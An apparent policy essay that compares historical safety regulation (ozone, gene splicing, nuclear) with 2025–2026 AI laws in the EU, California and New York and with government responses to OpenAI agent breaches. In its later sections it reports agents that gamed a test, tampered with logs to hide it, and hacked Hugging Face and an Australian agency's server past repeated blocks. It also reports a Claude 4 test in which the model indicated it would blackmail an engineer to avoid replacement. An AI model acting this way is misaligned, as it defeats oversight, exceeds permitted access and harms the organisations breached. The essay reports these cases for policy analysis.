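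In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out and included a procedure for tightening the limits later. In 1990 governments added a fund to help developing countries comply. Every country has since joined the protocol, and according to The Option Space, the world has phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

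Judging by the dates, the ozone hole played a smaller role in the Montreal Protocol than it is often given credit for. Governments had set their 1987 target before they knew about the hole, and when they signed the protocol, scientists had not yet established what caused it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had left the hole out of their scientific case for that reason. They relied on models of the upper atmosphere and on measurements showing that CFCs were building up there. The hole frightened the public and probably made it harder for governments to abandon the negotiations. It is difficult to say whether they would have agreed to a 50 percent cut without it.

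DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had opposed regulation but came out in favor of international limits in 1986. The Option Space explains that DuPont had developed profitable alternatives, so a phaseout now served its interests. That is partly right, but the alternatives were not yet on sale. DuPont had cut back its search for them around 1980, when regulation began to look unlikely. In 1986 it said it could produce substitutes in about five years if there was a market for them. CFCs were cheaper, so only regulation would create that market. The prospect of a rule therefore encouraged work on substitutes, and the rule became acceptable because substitutes were expected.

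American producers also had reason to fear that their government would act alone. A 1977 law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA to make it use this power, and the settlement set deadlines for a decision. If the United States was going to restrict CFCs anyway, a treaty would at least restrict European competitors too.

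President Reagan's administration generally disliked regulation, but Secretary of State George Shultz found the scientific evidence convincing and supported a strong treaty. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, brokered many of the compromises. None of these people or groups had the kind of structural power that miners had. The environmental lawyers relied on a statute, and the scientists relied on their credibility.

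I think the substitutes mattered more than the alarm over the ozone hole. The chemicals threatened the ozone layer in every use, but the 1978 ban covered only the use where they were cheap to replace. The hole then made the problem seem urgent just as replacements for the other uses were becoming feasible.

### Gene splicing

Biologists agreed on limits to gene splicing before it had hurt anyone. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in hamsters. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

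In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One involved genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other involved DNA from animal viruses. Researchers generally complied. The following February, about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how work could resume.

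They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. The safest experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones required sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They judged a few experiments too dangerous to do. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

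The guidelines bound institutions that received NIH money for this research, and other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grants. The penalty was loss of funding. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval. Private companies were free to ignore the guidelines, though most said they would comply. Congress considered several bills to cover everyone, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. In 1977 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted an ordinance that applied to every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded it.

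The gene-splicing rules are a clear exception to the claim that binding rules need a disaster, at least for the researchers who depended on federal money. No constituency of potential victims pushed for them either. Researchers whom the rules would restrict raised the alarm themselves.

Several things made it easier for them to agree. The field was small, most of its members depended on the same few funders, and laboratory workers would probably be the first to get sick if something went wrong. The precautions delayed everyone's work, so accepting them didn't put anyone far behind a rival. Hardly any money was at stake yet. Genentech, the first major company built on gene splicing, was founded in 1976, a year after Asilomar. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be liable for an accident, and many feared that Congress would write harsher rules if they did nothing.

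Even so, the agreement was not unanimous. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, argued at Asilomar for letting the work resume. The organizers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier but left important questions to others. From 1978 the NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated that most experiments were safer than people had feared. Much of that evidence came from experiments done under the guidelines, which weakens the argument that the precautions were unnecessary.

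### The conditions for turning an alarm into an agreement

The Option Space lists five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after an alarm: a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, a competent institution, a ready solution, and favorable politics. The last is close to Kingdon's politics stream and is hard to judge separately from the outcome, since a successful agreement is a sign that the politics were favorable. The table compares the cases on the other four conditions. It has separate entries for the two things governments negotiated after Chernobyl, and it adds COVID-19, which The Option Space also examined.

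| Case | Clear cause? | Harm across borders? | Institution | Ready and affordable remedy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | No | NRC, IAEA | Yes, within the US | Binding US rules, voluntary international guidelines |
| Chernobyl: warning and assistance | Yes | Yes | IAEA | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
| Chernobyl: reactor safety | Yes | Yes | IAEA | Costly for many plants | General convention after eight years |
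| Fukushima | Yes | Very little | IAEA | Not for older reactors | Voluntary plan, some national and EU rules |
| Ozone layer | Strong theory, but the hole was unexplained | Yes | UNEP | Within a few years | Binding limits on CFCs |
| COVID-19 | Origin disputed | Yes | World Health Organization | Partly | Treaty after more than three years, without enforcement |
| Gene splicing | No harm yet | No harm yet | NIH | Yes | Conditions on federal grants |

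The explanation that best fits the results is whether a remedy was available that could be adopted without great sacrifice. Governments and scientists made rules fairly quickly when they had one, and otherwise delayed or settled for promises. Harm across borders seems to matter for treaties but is not enough to secure them. COVID-19 killed people in every region of the world, and governments still took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement that the United States has not joined. The Option Space suggests that the dispute over the virus's origin was one obstacle. Competition for vaccines was another, because a government that shared doses gave up something its own citizens wanted.

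A competent institution was present in every case, so these cases can't show what happens without one. The Option Space argues plausibly that the 1986 conventions would have taken far longer without the IAEA, but its argument rests on how slowly other treaties progressed. The ozone case suggests that governments need a credible explanation of a danger more than proof of what caused a particular event.

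These conclusions depend on a small, non-random set of cases. The Option Space picked its cases partly because they were well documented and often come up in debates about AI. Nuclear history is especially popular, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 works that draw on it for lessons about AI. As with focusing events in general, people tend to forget the alarms that led to nothing. With so few cases and so many possible conditions, it is also easy to find a combination of conditions that fits every case. The Option Space calls its findings a rough map and warns that the conditions overlap.

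Governments have reached some agreements without an alarm of this kind. They signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, before any disaster in either place. The usual list of disasters also omits the gas leak at Bhopal in December 1984, which killed thousands of people in one Indian city, far more than died in the immediate aftermath of Chernobyl. The source of the gas was obvious, but the gas did not cross a border. The International Labour Organization did not adopt a convention on preventing major industrial accidents until 1993, and few countries have ratified it.

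## AI laws passed before any AI disaster: the European Union, California and New York

The European Union, California and New York all enacted safety rules for frontier AI before any AI disaster. The two state laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. No AI model had caused harm on that scale when legislators voted. AI had already caused other harms, such as deepfake pornography and biased decisions, but these laws have a different purpose. They are clear exceptions to the claim that binding rules need a disaster, though how strongly they count against it depends on what they require companies to do.

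### ChatGPT and the experts' warnings

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and governments soon began paying much more attention to AI. Leicht (2024) recalls in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that groups worried about frontier AI saw a policy window opening and worked hard to use it. The release had some features of a focusing event in Birkland's sense, since it was sudden and officials learned of it at the same time as the public. But it hurt nobody, so it qualifies only if a popular product can reveal possible future harm.

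Experts made most of the case that AI was dangerous. In 2023 several hundred of them, including the heads of major AI companies, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In January 2025 nearly 100 experts from 30 countries published the International AI Safety Report, which describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules might prove useless, but waiting for strong evidence might leave it too late to act.

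Legislators also heard about laboratory tests. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote before a vote, describes an MIT classroom exercise in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. It also describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4, after learning that engineers planned to replace it, indicated that it would blackmail one of them. Evidence like this is easier to dispute than a death toll. The MIT exercise, for example, had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it can't show how much the chatbots helped. Leicht thinks some warnings about AI and pathogens went further than the evidence, and that safety advocates lost credibility as a result.

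Harm from social media may have partly taken the place of a frontier AI disaster in motivating legislators. Julia Powles, who directs a technology policy institute at UCLA, says in The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* that policymakers feel they "missed a trick with social media" and don't want to repeat the mistake.

### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

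The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT helps explain why the version adopted in 2024 has rules for general-purpose models, but not why the EU decided to regulate AI. According to Leicht, safety advocates focused on getting the Act to cover these models. When the whole bill seemed likely to fail, they ended up on the same side as a broad coalition of civil society groups trying to save it.

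The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk". By default, this means models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold California later chose. Regulators can also consider other measures, such as how many people use a model. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office is responsible for implementing the rules.

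A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that don't must show that they meet the Act's binding obligations some other way (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The code covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over AI; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

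A company that signs must write a safety framework before it puts a model on the market. The framework sorts models into risk tiers by what they can do, and at least one tier must describe abilities that no current model has. The company also estimates when it might build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached, which gives the authorities time to prepare. It has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

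China acted even sooner after ChatGPT's release. Since August 2023, it has required providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The rules mainly concern the content of chatbots' answers, including whether they conform to "core socialist values", so they are better evidence that governments can act quickly than that governments will act against catastrophic risk.

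### SB 1047 and the veto

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a company would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. The company could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have set standards for independent audits.

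OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all lobbied against the bill, according to The New Republic. Supporters of open-source AI and many smaller companies also opposed it, and Leicht says they mostly continued to after Wiener made substantial concessions. Eight members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. They called it "skewed" toward hypothetical dangers and said it largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and job losses. The mine owners who fought regulation for decades could hardly have made the same argument, because mine explosions had already happened.

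AI safety groups supported SB 1047, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, endorsed it. Leicht worried that such allies could hurt the cause, because critics could easily accuse a union of wanting to slow AI down for its own benefit. Anthropic asked for changes, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, though he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might become just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to the largest models even for basic tasks. He also wanted any law to rest on more evidence about how AI was developing.

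### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom asked three experts to lead a study: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The New Republic points out that Li also ran an AI company that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in.

The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June. It argued that evidence-based policy should draw on predictions, simulations and the history of other industries as well as observed harms, so governments need not wait for people to get hurt. One of its examples was the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer. AI companies likewise know the most about their own models, so the report recommended that they publish safety information and report incidents. It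 also favored whistleblower protections and outside evaluation, but endorsed no particular bill.

Senator Scott Wiener had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. His July 9, 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, announced that he was rewriting the bill to follow the report. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes that year's focus on transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

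The law applies to models above the same computing threshold as SB 1047, but most of its duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue:

- They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it.
- When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how far outsiders took part.
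- They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.
- They must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.
- They may not retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law.

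The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks these rules for up to $1 million per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the provisions dropped between the two bills, including the shutdown requirement, pre-training duties and annual audits.

Legislators weakened SB 53 late in the process. According to the committee analysis, to satisfy opponents they dropped audits that would have started in 2030, lowered the $10 million maximum fine, and raised the $100 million revenue threshold. The California report had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small companies can also build risky models. Business groups then quoted that warning as a reason to oppose the bill as written.

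More than 50 organizations registered support for SB 53. Besides AI safety groups, they included the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU California, an ironworkers' council, and several parents' and children's groups. SAG-AFTRA was not on the list. Nine business associations opposed the bill or wanted more changes. Three of them, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wrote a joint letter objecting to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, for his documents about it.

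Anthropic supported SB 53 more firmly than it had SB 1047. The company wrote that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and several competitors already followed, and that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. The bill would therefore require little change from Anthropic and stop rivals from gaining an advantage by doing less. DuPont had a similar reason to accept limits on CFCs once it expected regulation anyway.

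After the veto of SB 1047, Leicht predicted that opponents would be more effective the next time. They failed to stop SB 53, but they are probably one reason it was so much weaker than the earlier bill.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act as amended, in force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks | Yes | No | No |
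| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | For some employees | None |

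### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that they introduced the amendment in January and that it became law in March. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls the removal of the ban on risky releases perhaps the most significant change. The amendment also reduced the fines and brought most other provisions into line with California's, though New York's law has no whistleblower protections. It delayed the effective date from March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed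 the act, to January 1, 2027.

New York's law is still stricter than California's in some ways. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large developers from building, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state until they file a statement identifying their owners and contacts. A new office in the Department of Financial Services collects these statements, and the companies pay its costs. The office can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, without going back to the legislature. But a company that doesn't file owes only $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

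New York spent the autumn of 2026 preparing to enforce the law. In September, its AI oversight office had just hired its first full-time employee (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Companies have been able to register since November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James, who can sue companies for violations, announced a special enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding laws like these would generally take an act of Congress.

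### Specialists and donors as a constituency

Nobody went on strike for these laws, and no victims' association demanded them. The public was divided about AI. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited.

The most persistent supporters were a fairly small, donor-backed network of researchers, lawyers and advocates. They meet part of the definition of an organized constituency, because they had money and kept going after a veto. But they had few members and very little structural power, since no AI company would have had to stop work if they stopped theirs. SB 53's long list of supporters included large unions, but adding a name to a list takes little effort. The main benefit for labor organizations specifically was three of the 14 seats on a committee to plan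 a public computing center.

People in such a network can also develop close ties to the industry they want to regulate. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and twelve coauthors, is a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. According to its author notes, Cuéllar, who helped lead the California report, has since joined Anthropic, and one of the guide's advisers has gone to OpenAI. Two authors now work for Coefficient Giving, a major donor to AI safety work, and another is at the California office that receives incident reports. The state needs these people's expertise, but a regulator may hesitate to offend companies where its staff and advisers might want to work. Miners who campaigned for safety laws had less reason for such hesitation because they seldom had the chance to become mine owners.

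The closest historical parallel is probably the earthquake program that experts persuaded Congress to create in 1977. Like other policies that lack an organized constituency, SB 53 requires planning and disclosure but contains few orders that officials can enforce. A small group of specialists was enough to pass a modest law, but the stronger provisions of both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act failed. The two state laws are therefore strong evidence that a disaster isn't necessary, but only weak evidence that an organized constituency isn't necessary.

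The companies have also organized, as Olson's theory predicts. According to The New Republic, leaders of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz are backing a $100 million political fund to fight regulation.

### Disclosure laws and what states have added

A skeptic could compare these state laws to the act that created the Bureau of Mines. The Bureau could study dangers but couldn't make mine owners remove them. Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety framework and can later weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't let any official order a dangerous model out of use. Unlike the early Bureau, California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but a $1 million fine is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company required to have a framework.

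The reporting duty has a large gap because late amendments limited several kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. For example, a company's loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which can count without causing harm, but only if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk.

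The gap mattered in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the breach serious enough to require a report under SB 53. Wiener responded that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. Although legislators acted before any disaster, the reporting rule they wrote mostly applies after one has happened.

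SB 53's whistleblower protection is also narrow. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that made it cover fewer people. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, but not contractors, including outside auditors and the testers companies hire to attack their models. An engineer who works on something else and notices a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal acts.

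Supporters answer that states can build on disclosure requirements. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors free markets, writes in the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is "the right starting point" for such a fast-changing technology. Ziosi and coauthors describe SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws and call it a critical first step.

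By July 2026 Illinois had enacted a law similar to California's, with an added requirement for independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Proposals for such audits predate that summer's AI incidents, since the California report had mentioned bills requiring them a year earlier. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom signed bills on chatbots and independent audits in 2026. Hochul has said that New York could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks, and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

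These additions came much faster than the early mining laws. Congress took 31 years to let the Bureau of Mines inspect coal mines and another 11 to let it close them, and each step followed major explosions. But so far states have mostly added more disclosure and checking, and none of the three state laws restores SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. The public can also report incidents, but the office doesn't have to review those reports. Near misses would be the most useful evidence for anyone trying to strengthen the law before a disaster, but the summaries may leave out most of them if companies report only what the law requires.

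## The 2026 OpenAI agent breaches and the responses in Washington and Canberra

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and of an Australian government agency. An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with many steps and little supervision. Neither breach caused any deaths, so both were warning shots rather than disasters. They are useful to compare because the same company was responsible for both, and two governments had to decide how to respond within a few months of each other. By early December, neither national legislature had passed a new law, but Australia had promised a regulator with the power to penalize AI companies, while the Trump administration had obtained voluntary commitments.

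### What the agents did

The Hugging Face breach grew out of a cybersecurity test. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described it to a Senate subcommittee. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), he testified that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 eventually took part in compromising Hugging Face. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs. He called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

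The Australian breach had a more ordinary start, on June 19 Australian time, when an internal OpenAI model was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. The model, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency. It then got into a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. There it read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server.

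The direct harm was small in both cases. The attack on Hugging Face compromised part of its infrastructure. The Australian website held figures on matters such as health spending, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or other personal information. People were alarmed because nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said the model "didn't accept no for an answer" and found a way around the blocks it kept running into (*Press conference*, 2026).

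### Who knew first

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, but Australians waited much longer to learn of the Medicare breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, after searching billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the message the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office was told nine days after the email arrived, and Albanese told the public on September 24, about 14 weeks after the breach.

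Neither breach fits the part of Birkland's definition that requires policymakers and the public to learn of an event at the same time. OpenAI knew about the Australian breach at least six weeks before the public did, and the government knew two weeks before. The emails show that officials worried the company would announce the breach before they were ready to. A mine explosion is obvious to everyone nearby, but an agent's misbehavior during a training run may be visible only to the company that runs it, and only if the company looks. The company can then choose whether and when to tell people. A reporting rule therefore helps determine whether incidents like these become focusing events at all.

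Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, raised this problem at the Senate hearing, saying policymakers don't know how many such incidents occur because companies may never report them. More came to light once OpenAI started looking, and by mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

### Whether California's reporting rule applied

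OpenAI is based in San Francisco, but California decided that SB 53 did not require the company to report the Hugging Face breach, in which nobody was hurt.

The state could arguably have decided otherwise, because the law's category for models that deceive their developers doesn't require an injury. Painter's account of agents interfering with logs sounds very much like such deception. However, the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The first condition may have been met, because OpenAI's test was about cybersecurity rather than deception. The second is harder to judge, because an official could see 700 agents cooperating in an unauthorized attack as clear evidence of greater danger, or as a serious hack that came nowhere near killing 50 people.

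SB 53 would have been even harder to apply to the Medicare breach, which involved no known deception of OpenAI. Even if the law had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach to California's emergency office, not to the Australian government, whose website the model had entered. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days after its security team recorded the breach, almost twice the time SB 53 allows for reporting a qualifying incident.

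### Washington from July to September

The first bill came on July 23, days after OpenAI's disclosure, when Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model that put human life or the economy at risk, and could step in when a model carried out a risky action its developer had not intended (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). The bill would also require companies to report incidents (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*).

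Lieu and Moran were acting as policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's sense, since the shutdown requirement dated back to California's SB 1047. A kill switch may not have helped, because nobody can order a shutdown without knowing that something is wrong, and OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach nearly two months after it happened. The reporting requirement might do more good than the switch, particularly if it made companies monitor their agents closely enough to detect breaches.

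Little else happened in Congress until September. On September 8 researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was resigning from Anthropic because he thought it and its competitors cared more about beating each other than about safety. Two days later Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI the same day to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated thoroughly and published a detailed account.

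By then the heads of several AI companies were asking for more government oversight, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. President Trump led the opposition. On September 14 he dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Vice President JD Vance urged caution, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, mostly deferred to the White House. Democrats wanted a stronger response. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia and former technology executive, has spent years trying to pass technology laws. He said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment", which is close to the claim that disasters are necessary.

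Companies rarely demand rules that the government doesn't want to impose, and the coal operators never did. But companies give up very little by asking for oversight in general. They should be judged by whether they support specific bills that would constrain them, and OpenAI's record on that is poor. The company lobbied against SB 1047, and its leaders have backed a political fund to fight regulation.

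### The Senate hearing

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on September 30. He said he had invited Altman, who declined to appear. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, told the senators that the recent incidents were "our warning shots" and that they might not be so lucky next time. He recommended independent evaluation throughout a model's development, closer monitoring, and keeping models' reasoning readable to people. He also admitted that researchers can't reliably monitor a model whose reasoning people can't follow.

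Hawley preferred to make companies pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that existing negligence, product liability and consumer protection laws might allow some claims. Criminal law is harder to apply because many offenses depend on intent, and perhaps nobody intended these break-ins. Ohm suggested strict liability when an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, which would make the company pay even if nobody could show that it was careless.

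Liability appeals to people who distrust regulators because it needs no agency or technical standards. But it works badly for near misses. A company that had to pay only for actual damage would have owed Australia very little for the Medicare breach. Neither of the summer's breaches clearly falls within Ohm's categories. Lawmakers could penalize unauthorized access itself, whatever the loss, but they would then be writing a safety rule rather than just requiring companies to compensate for damage.

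The senators disagreed most about China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, worried that slowing development would put the United States at a disadvantage if China didn't adopt similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly restricts the internet would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. His point is a good one about rules on containment and reporting, but a weaker answer to Ernst, who was talking about a pause. Much of the debate doesn't distinguish such rules from a pause, which makes modest rules look more burdensome than they are.

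On September 29 a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated the state's computer access law. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and isn't asking for money. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. If the suit succeeds, the court would impose a binding duty on one company under a law that wasn't written with AI agents in mind.

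### The White House accord

On the same day, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the accord isn't limited to machines that surpass people.

Two months later, on December 3, the White House announced deadlines for the accord. It said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

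SB 53 requires no audits, so the accord is more demanding than California's law in this respect. Trump also agreed to it just two weeks after calling such efforts a conspiracy. But a company that misses the December deadline will have broken a promise rather than a law, and the possible consequences are not a dependable way to enforce a safety standard. The company might lose the administration's goodwill, which could matter if it wants government contracts. If it advertised an audit it never had, a regulator could perhaps argue that it had deceived the public.

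INPO, the nuclear industry's voluntary body, was backed by a federal regulator that could shut down a plant, but no federal agency has comparable power over AI models. The accord could still change how the companies work, much as the 1941 mine inspection act may have saved lives without being binding. But mine inspectors published their findings, so the accord's value may depend on whether anyone outside the companies and the White House sees the auditors' reports.

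### Rival bills and preemption

Congress had other proposals besides the Kill Switch bill. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, nine months before the first breach. It would require developers to put their most advanced models through a federal testing program before release, and fine those who refused at least $1 million a day. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026, is at the opposite extreme from the accord. It would outlaw AI that greatly exceeds human abilities and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

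All of these bills face a dispute about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The dispute began before the breaches. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order that December, Trump set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for draft legislation to override them, but the laws in California, New York and Illinois still stand.

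Supporters of preemption argue that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules for one model, and that a state legislature shouldn't set policy for the whole country. The first argument isn't very strong yet because the California and New York laws are similar, but it will get stronger if more states add their own requirements. Opponents fear that Congress would remove the state rules and put little or nothing in their place. A federal law could set a minimum and let states go further, as federal mine safety law does, but companies that want uniform rules have little reason to support such a law.

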